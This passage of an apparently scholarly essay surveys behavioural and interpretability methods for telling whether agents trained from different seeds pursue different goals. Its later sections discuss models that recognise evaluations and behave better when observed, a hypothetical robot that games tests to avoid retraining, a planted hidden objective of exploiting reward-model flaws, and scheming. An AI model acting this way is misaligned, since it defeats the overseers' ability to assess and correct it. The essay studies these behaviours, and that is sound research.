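Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *P*_a contains the probabilities of moving between states after action *a*, and *P*_π contains the corresponding probabilities for an agent that follows *π*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay. The term (*I* − *γP*_π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state, so the inequality means that the agent never gains by taking some other action and then returning to its policy. Many reward functions usually satisfy these conditions. *R* = 0 always does, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

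Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity in two. Some of it is only a choice of units. If we double all the rewards, or add 5 to each, an optimal agent behaves the same way in every environment, so no test of behaviour could detect the change. The rest comes from having run too few experiments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It might value only *x*, or it might also value another square, *y*, somewhat less. Moving the walls shows that it also values *y*, because the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

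The same method can show how much more B values one place than another. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and each trip ends on arrival. If B goes to a charging point 4 steps away when the bay is only 2 steps away, then 0.9⁴*R*(charging point) ≥ 0.9²*R*(bay), so B values the bay at most 81% as much as the charging point. If B then chooses a bay 4 steps away over a charging point 11 steps away, it values the bay at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as much. Together, the two choices show that B values the bay between 48% and 81% as much as the charging point.

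An experimenter who can decide what every action does in every state can recover the agent's whole reward function, except for its units, to any precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each experiment shows what the agent would do in every state, so about twenty experiments are enough for 100 states and a precision of 0.01.

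Nobody has that much control over a real building. In a more realistic simulation, Amin and Singh could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate of these values from a single maze was typically off by more than 5 points for at least one square. They found it effective to use several mazes in turn, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

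These results need strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every environment and keep the same reward function, and the experimenter has to know how each environment works and the agent's discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the agent may be irrational, watching it in more environments doesn't necessarily help. For example, a robot that minimises −*R* behaves the same in every maze as one that maximises *R*. It is also doubtful that a trained network acts optimally on the unfamiliar inputs used in seed studies.

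### A protocol for *N* seeds

Suppose a laboratory trains 50 of the delivery robots with different seeds, and some of them take their parcels to the charging point after the bay moves. The laboratory suspects that the robots have acquired one of two goals. It could investigate in seven steps:

1. Confirm that all the robots perform equally well in training.
2. Check that they are competent in new buildings where the two goals call for the same behaviour.
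3. Separate the two goals, changing one feature at a time.
4. Vary the obstacles and starting points.
5. Raise the cost of each option.
6. See whether brief fine-tuning removes the difference.
7. Compare the variation between robots with the variation within each robot.

Before it looks at the other results, the laboratory should decide how much difference in training performance it will tolerate. Otherwise it may be tempted to dismiss a robot with inconvenient results as badly trained. The two clusters of BERT copies differed by only half a point in-distribution, and even that gap made their disagreement harder to interpret.

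To check competence, the laboratory puts the bay and the charging point side by side at the far end of an unfamiliar building. Both goals then require the same trip, so a robot that gets lost has a capability problem. The laboratory repeats the trial with one place at the far end and the other near the start, then swaps them. It already knows from the first trial whether each robot can drive to the far end, and can now compare which place each one chooses.

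A robot that prefers "the charging point" may be responding to only the bay, the yellow sign or the cable, so the laboratory should move these one at a time to tell the goals apart. Making the same choice on one such test is weak evidence that the robots have the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents mostly made the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but split when the line was green.

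Obstacles and starting points help distinguish a goal from a simple heuristic, as B's detour round the shelf did. But a new obstacle can make the task harder, and a robot may fail for that reason alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a language-model agent's behaviour held up under changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult, but was sensitive to increases in difficulty. The laboratory should therefore include layouts that look different but require equally long and complicated trips.

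Making an option gradually harder to reach gives more detailed information than observing a single choice. For each robot, the laboratory can move the charging point further away until the robot switches to the bay. Two robots that both prefer the charging point may switch at very different distances, which would suggest that they weigh the same goals differently. A robot that never switches might have either a reflex or a very strong preference. Switching could also result from a rule such as "go to the sign unless it looks small".

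The laboratory can test for such a rule by making B wait at a gate instead of driving further. If B will drive seven extra steps to reach the charging point, and its choice depends on the delay, it should also wait about seven steps at a gate. There is no reason to expect this match if B follows a rule about the apparent size of the sign. The test works only if B has learned how gates behave.

Fine-tuning can test whether an ability is missing, as it did when BERT was retrained on a few hundred extra sentences. The laboratory copies each robot that goes to the charging point and trains the copy on a few deliveries to the moved bay. A copy that changes quickly already had the ability it needed. This test can't distinguish a goal from a heuristic, since either might change quickly. Checking whether a copy retrained in one building also behaves differently in others would be more informative,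 because a single goal would probably carry over better than a collection of local habits. The laboratory should also train copies of the other robots to go to the charging point, to see whether one behaviour is easier to teach than the other.

### Variation between seeds and within one

If the 50 robots go to the charging point in half of all trials, either half of them always go there or each of them goes there half the time. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that robot *i* goes to the charging point and *p̄* the average over all *N* robots. The variance of a single trial by a randomly chosen robot is

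*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The variance in whether robots trained from different seeds go to the charging point has two parts: variance within robots and variance between them. If half the robots always go there and half never do, the variance within robots is 0 and the variance between them is 0.25. If every robot goes there half the time, the variance within robots is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0. Only the variance between robots can be evidence that different seeds led to different goals.

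The experimenter has to estimate the *p*ᵢ from a limited number of trials. With 20 trials each, 50 identical robots that effectively toss a coin would produce shares with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Some would go to the charging point in about a quarter of their trials and others in about three quarters, and the laboratory could easily mistake this for a difference in preferences. Jordan's correction for image classifiers deals with the same problem. More trials also reduce it, provided that the trials differ enough to be separate pieces of evidence.

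### Competence and proxy return in practice

The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* include versions of two of these steps, the competence check and the separation of the goals. In these experiments, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

The agent is a mouse in one of three kinds of maze. In the first, it should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and in the second, cheese that is usually on a dish. The third resembles Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests. Most of its training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests.

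The experimenters varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. With ordinary training, the agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Below these thresholds, they stayed competent but, judging by their returns under the two goals, behaved as if they were pursuing the proxy.

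Some of the test mazes had no solution, so a low score did not always mean that an agent had failed. The experimenters compared the scores with those of agents trained only on distinguishing levels. A seed study could make the same kind of comparison to estimate how well a competent robot with the intended goal would do in its test buildings.

The experimenters also tested agents in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. Agents from better training methods, or with more distinguishing levels in training, found the cheese in more of its positions. The increase was gradual, so asking whether an agent pursues "the cheese" or "the corner" can be too crude, because an agent may go to the cheese in some positions and ignore it in others. A test with only one new position would miss this.

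The experimenters had to know the proxy to design these tests, but the paper's preferred training method doesn't require that knowledge. An adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible, and the agent trains on those levels. The most capable adversary could edit levels and was given the best possible return for each. Agents trained with it were highly robust in all three kinds of maze, even when only one level in 100,000 of the underlying distribution was distinguishing.

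A laboratory could use a similar search to find test situations for its seeds without first guessing what they might have learned. But the search can go wrong if the adversary has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's past attempts. In the chest mazes, the agents rarely did well in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better they could have done. A search based on the seeds' past results could likewise overlook a situation that all of them handle badly.

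The paper plots mean returns over several seeds with their standard errors, which is enough to compare training methods. A study of differences between seeds would need the results for each seed, because the mean can't show whether half the agents learned the intended goal or all of them partly learned it.

### How strongly does a goal predict behaviour?

A laboratory with many seeds and several candidate goals could score how well each goal fits each seed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it optimises a utility function *U* than by guessing at random.

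For a single choice among *k* options, the prediction gives each action *a* a probability proportional to e^(*βU*(*a*)). The number *β* represents how reliably the system optimises. At 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it takes the best option more and more often. The score is

MEG = max over *β* of E[log *π*_β(*a*) − log(1/*k*)],

where *π*_β(*a*) is the predicted probability of the action that the system takes.

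MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.8, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2 (0.69), the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour perfectly. This is the ambiguity between *R* and −*R* again. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. That would require an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since it rules out a mouse that wants the cheese but is systematically wrong about how to get it.

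The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the scores of optimal policies. These policies' scores with respect to the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have done well. Experimenters who want to detect a goal should therefore use tests that few other policies would pass.

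MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on which outcomes the experimenter includes. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always say that the system's goal was to do exactly what it did. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

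Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A gap between two seeds' scores is therefore not enough to show that they have different goals. Starting both seeds from the same range of places would help.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An experimenter can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But we can't tell from a high score whether the system values the nearer outcome for itself. For example, a robot that delivered parcels only to avoid retraining would still look strongly directed towards delivering them.

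### Do language models use the abilities they have?

MEG does not separate a lack of motivation from a lack of skill, because a mouse that often loses its way also scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return).

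They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model's towers could average 17 cm given its measuring ability but actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

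Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. They all took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given configuration, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the configuration.

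The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance somewhat, but left it well short of what its abilities allowed. These results suggest that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, so it might be useful for comparing models from different training seeds. Everitt and colleagues did not make that comparison. The "30 seeds" in their experiment are repeated runs of the same trained model.

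A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short. A model that takes only one measurement might be pursuing the task with little effort, or balancing the task against a preference for finishing quickly. In a seed study, a difference in goals could therefore look like a difference in effort.

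### Systematic and incoherent errors

When a model makes a mistake, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to ask whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts,

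error = bias² + variance,

and call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means that the model's errors are perfectly consistent, and 1 means that they are all inconsistent.

In the usual version of this decomposition, the variance comes from retraining a model with different seeds or data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and run it at least 30 times on each question, usually changing only the random choices in generating text. The two versions can give very different results, because seeds can disagree unpredictably even when each one is consistent. Suppose half of the 50 robots always go to the charging point when they should go to the bay. Each of these robots has an error-incoherence of 0. But if we score a trip to the charging point as an error of 1 and treat the 50 robots as repeated draws from one training procedure, the bias² and the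 variance are both 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Every model's errors became more incoherent as it reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, runs with longer reasoning were more incoherent, with similar accuracy. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

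Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that larger networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

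They take these results to suggest that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The results are good evidence that current models' failures on long tasks involve a lot of noise, which could easily look like a difference in goals in a seed study that runs each model only once. The results are weaker evidence about the models' goals. In the optimiser experiment, the networks' errors became more incoherent even as their objective became more correct, so incoherent errors don't show that a system lacks an objective. A system can also make consistent errors without pursuing anything, as the BERT copy did when it scored 0% on subject-object swaps by making the same mistake every time.

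The choice of tasks also favours the accident picture. The main measurements require tasks with a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for these tasks did not differ meaningfully from what the developers intended. They worry that bias would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The worry about scheming also concerns goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, and a model with such a goal may make no errors until it meets a situation where those goals call for different behaviour.

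### When a model recognises the test

All these tests rely on a model acting in a test as it would elsewhere. The maze agents cannot tell that they are being tested, but language models sometimes can, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers and outside testers have found recent models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or is probably an evaluation, and some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think so. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

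Evaluation awareness undermines one assumption behind Amin and Singh's reply, that the experimenter knows how the environment works. Suppose a robot expects the laboratory to retrain it if it takes a parcel to the charging point. The experimenter believes that the trip ends at the bay, but the robot expects that delivering the parcel there will also let it keep its present goal. Even if the robot behaves optimally, an experimenter who leaves out this consequence will infer the wrong reward function.

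Evaluation awareness can make comparisons between seeds misleading. If two models have the same unintended goal but only one recognises the test, they will appear to have different goals. Two models with different goals may behave identically if both recognise the test.

Tests from the same laboratory tend to share giveaways, so a model that recognises one of them may well recognise them all. Running more of these tests therefore helps less than it would if the model recognised each one independently. With an independent 90% chance of recognising each test, a model would recognise all of a set of 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

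Experimenters can build tests from records of real use, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. They can also vary only the signs of observation. If a robot delivers to the bay when there is a camera in the corridor and to the charging point when there isn't, a simple preference between the two places can't explain the difference. If the camera makes no difference, the robot may be indifferent to observation, or it may have concluded that the laboratory is watching either way. The test is therefore most reliable for models that can't tell a test from ordinary use. But those models are also unlikely to scheme, because a schemer has to understand when it is in training.

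## Can looking inside the models show which goal each seed has?

Behaviour in tests can be misleading, so researchers also look at a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. Activations can reveal things that behaviour does not, but finding something in a network that resembles a goal is much easier than showing that the network pursues it.

### What would count as evidence?

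Suppose engineers can record and change the activations of the delivery robots A and B. To show that A aims for the bay and B for the charging point, they would need to establish four things:

1. Each robot's network represents its target, meaning that some of its activations vary with where the target is.
2. Changing those activations changes where the robot goes, in the way the hypothesis predicts.
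3. The activations play the same role in unfamiliar buildings, on detours and from new starting points.
4. The engineers can find the corresponding activations in both robots, so that they are comparing like with like.

A common way to find a representation is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. The probe takes the activations as a list of numbers *g*, computes a weighted sum *w*ₖ · *g* for each possible answer *k*, and picks the answer with the highest sum. Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w*ₖ, not the network. Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

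A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Suppose the last layer of each robot's network receives two numbers at a junction. The number *b* is +1 if the bay is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and *c* does the same for the charging point. The robot turns right if *ub* + *vc* is positive and left if it is negative. In A, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. In B, *u* = 0 and *v* = 1.

A linear probe would read both locations perfectly in both robots. Even a robot that never goes to the charging point may have to represent it to avoid crashing into it. The engineers would see the difference between the robots only by intervening. Reversing *b* makes only A turn the other way, and reversing *c* makes only B turn the other way.

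Interventions can also help separate goals from beliefs. If B aims for the bay but expects it to be next to the charging point, changing B's representation of the bay's location should redirect it. But B might use the same activations to represent both places, in which case the engineers would struggle to tell which one they had changed.

### Editing a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

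Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese gave the right answer 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as the number of steps from that square to the cheese, gave the right answer 82.4% of the time. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. If so, two seeds could have the same goals but switch between them in different circumstances.

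The researchers found 11 channels (out of 128) about halfway through the network that track the cheese. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, and its high values move with the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the separating square changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. So the channels affect the agent's choice mostly by carrying the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information too.

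The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it sometimes ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still. This suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

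This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose actions. But the edits mostly changed where the network represented the cheese as being, not whether the agent went for it. In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted this difference while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but in many mazes it behaved just as if someone had hidden the cheese, so the subtraction was more like changing a belief than changing a goal.

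The same method gave a vector for the top right corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. If the strength of a goal could be adjusted up and down this way, subtracting the vector should have had an effect too.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze agent might just be drawn towards cheese without predicting anything. Sokoban is a better test of planning because the agent has to push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

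Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent built without an explicit model of the game or a search procedure. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. For upward pushes, a probe that read the network's activations for a square and its neighbours had an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A probe that read the same part of the board directly scored 0.40, so most of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed.

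Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan. The agent seems to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turn out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's plan by adding the probes' weights to the activations, so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long one as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28–34% and 4–32% of levels, respectively.

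This agent comes close to having a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, because it appears to choose actions by predicting where they lead. The edits show that the plan guides the agent's actions. But they changed its route and left its destination the same, so they don't show which feature of a target square makes the agent push boxes there.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar agent's plan can be read without probes. Some channels in the agent's network are active on the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as holding the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random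 37 of the plan channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

They also found the weights that build the plan. Some of these weights extend a route one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a route and erase it. This is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe alone, because it shows how the network turns the board into a plan and the plan into a move.

Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one seed in detail and then checked their findings on four others. They labelled each channel automatically by how well it predicted later movements, and found similar plan-building weights in all four.

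These seeds therefore seem to plan in much the same way. But if one in five seeds learned a different mechanism, researchers who examined only five seeds would miss it about a third of the time. The agents also all learned the same game, so the results don't show whether they would choose the same targets if the features of a target square no longer occurred together.

### Looking for a hidden objective

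The maze and Sokoban researchers had a good idea of what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify an objective they had not been told about.

Researchers gave a language model the goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training by estimating how highly people would rate them. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

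Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to make the model reveal its objective, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

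This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that access to the model's internals explains the difference between the teams. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. A feature that responds to reward models could also reflect what the model learned about them in training, whether or not its goal was to please them.

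The teams all investigated the same model, so the audit doesn't show whether they could have told two seeds apart. The audit also had a clear right answer because the researchers had planted the objective. An objective that arose by chance might be less well defined and leave no obvious trace in the training data.

### Combining behaviour and internals in a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also describes probes trained to reconstruct a grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as the model moved around it. In 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%. The reconstructions usually placed the goal close to its true location but showed the walls only vaguely.

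This reconstruction can help explain mistakes. If a model's move is wrong on the real grid but right on the grid it represents, the model may have the right goal and a false belief about the grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid.

I wouldn't put much weight on this number, because there are only four possible moves and some bad moves will match the reconstruction by chance. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did.

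The experimenters also tried to show that the model uses this information, by replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, at the words describing the grid or just before the chosen move. Replacing them in a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map didn't change its choices. So the experimenters couldn't show that the model used the information about the goal where the probes found it.

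The studies that edited activations compare as follows:

| Study | What the activations represent | Effect of changing them | New situations | Training seeds examined inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Location of the cheese | Often redirected the agent | New mazes, though edits worked less well far from the route to the corner | One |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned movements | Usually changed the route | Examples with extra boxes, or walls that appear during play | One main agent |
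| Taufeeque and colleagues | Planned movements and target locations | Often changed the next move | A 40-by-40 level after training on 10-by-10 boards, with some weights scaled up | Five |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Map of the grid and planned moves | Changed choices only when made in all layers at once | Grids of various sizes with more or fewer walls | One |

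Some of these studies compare fewer seeds than they appear to. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, but the region where the cheese could appear was a different size for each one, so the networks differ in their training data. Bush and colleagues mention five seeds, but these were used to train probes that all read the same agent.

### Matching one seed to another

Comparing seeds is difficult because the units in a network have no fixed order. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their weights, the network computes the same function. Channel 55 tracks the cheese in one maze network, but it might do something unrelated in the same kind of network trained from another seed.

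Researchers can instead match units by function, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they labelled channels by the movements each channel predicted. They can also compare whole layers without deciding what any unit means.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared layers of the 100 copies of BERT by stitching them together. They took the first *l* layers of one copy, *f*, and fed their output into the remaining layers of another, *g*:

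stitched(*x*) = *g*₍>*l*₎(*f*₍≤*l*₎(*x*)).

If the stitched model performs well, *g* can use the information that *f* produces. Stitching usually needs an extra layer to translate between the two networks. Brown and colleagues did not need one, probably because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights and their units still corresponded.

They chose the ten copies that did best on HANS's misleading overlap examples and the ten that did worst, then stitched together pairs from within each group and across the two groups. They measured the stitched models' accuracy on MNLI, the in-distribution task. Stitching two copies from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Stitching copies from different groups reduced it slightly in the early layers, but greatly when more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy. CKA, a statistical measure of similarity,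 also showed the difference in the later layers.

This fits the idea that the low-scoring copies could use grammar but didn't. All the copies seem to build similar features in their early layers and then use them differently. But we should expect copies of one pretrained model to have similar early layers, and layers that are interchangeable on MNLI may not contain the grammatical information HANS requires. One could check by training a probe for subjects and objects in each copy and then altering the features it finds.

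Brown and colleagues also didn't quite use stitching to predict OOD scores. They chose the copies with the most extreme scores and then found an internal difference between them. They didn't try to sort all 100 copies using stitching alone, whereas Juneja and colleagues had grouped the copies by the loss surface without using HANS.

### Does greater similarity inside mean more similar behaviour?

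Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether measures of internal similarity track differences in behaviour. One of the measures was CKA. Let *A* and *B* hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with one row per unit, one column per input, and each unit's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖*AB*ᵀ‖² / (‖*AA*ᵀ‖ ‖*BB*ᵀ‖),

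where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the activations match up to a rotation and a change of scale. Another measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over.

These measures can disagree about the same networks. By a third measure, PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models from different seeds were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer in the same model. CKA didn't have this problem, but it was insensitive to lost information. When researchers removed directions of variation from a layer's activations, starting with the least prominent, they had to remove 97% of them before CKA showed a bigger difference than a change of seed did. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of a sentence had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives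 50%.

For a fairer test, they took the copy of BERT with the best score on the misleading overlap examples and measured how far every other copy was from it, both internally and in score. They calculated the rank correlation between the two distances, which is 1 if both distances rank the copies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated this with models whose pretraining seeds also differed, and with image classifiers.

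| What differed | OOD test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | Misleading overlap examples | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of image classifiers | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not calculated |

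The first row is a success because the activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences and still carried information about performance on HANS. But as in the stitching experiment, the comparison relied on the OOD scores, which the researchers used here to choose the reference copy.

The other rows are more worrying for seed studies because the measures gave little information about OOD performance when the networks didn't share pretrained weights. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because scores varied less on these tests, or because it is harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at the same time.

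Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't identify a goal. At the junction, the layer that feeds A's decision has exactly the same activations as the corresponding layer in B, so their CKA would be 1, but the robots turn in different directions. Two robots could also represent the same goal in very different ways. Researchers can use similarity measures to decide where to look, but they have to intervene on the model to find out what a difference does.

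### Several explanations for one network

Looking inside a network also doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many explanations passed the usual tests. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network led to the same problem, because several algorithms could fit, and the same algorithm could fit in several places.

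A researcher who finds a cheese-tracking mechanism in one maze network and a corner-seeking mechanism in another could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two seeds have different goals. Both networks might contain both mechanisms, as the one that Mini and colleagues studied seems to. To rule this out, the researcher would have to look for every candidate mechanism in every seed and compare how strongly each one affects behaviour.

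Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. I think this is the right standard for most questions in seed studies. Where two explanations predict different behaviour, engineers can usually test which one is right.

The reply is less convincing for scheming, because it may be impossible to safely create the situations that matter most. Two explanations might predict the same behavior in every test a laboratory can run, but different behavior if the model could no longer be retrained.

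### When the tool has a seed too

Sparse autoencoders are also trained from random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between seeds. They conclude that these features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

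If an autoencoder finds a feature for flattery in one model and not in another, the models may not differ at all, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can also find different features. A researcher can measure this effect by training several autoencoders on each model. Suppose two autoencoders share 30% of their features when trained on the same model, and 28% when trained on models from different seeds. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the seeds would then come from the autoencoders.

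Linear probes seem to be less sensitive to their own seeds, at least in Sokoban. When Bush and colleagues retrained their probes from five seeds, the success rates of their edits had a standard deviation of at most 2.4 percentage points. This is probably because the researchers specify what a probe should find, so chance has less influence on the result. But this also means researchers can't use a probe to discover a goal that nobody thought of.

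Probes also need the right training data. A probe trained to detect the coin using only CoinRun's training levels could learn to detect the wall beside it instead. The experimenter needs images where the coin and the wall are apart, even if the network being studied never saw such images in training.

### Predicting the test before running it

In the most informative experiment, researchers would apply the same causal analysis to many seeds and predict what each one will do before anyone runs the OOD test. They would publicly register their methods and predictions so that they couldn't adjust them after seeing the results.

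Sokoban would be a good setting because there is already evidence that agents plan in it. Suppose the target squares in every training level are red and starred. Researchers train 100 agents from different seeds and check that they solve new levels of this kind equally well. Each agent might have learned to push boxes to red squares, to starred squares, or only to squares that are both red and starred.

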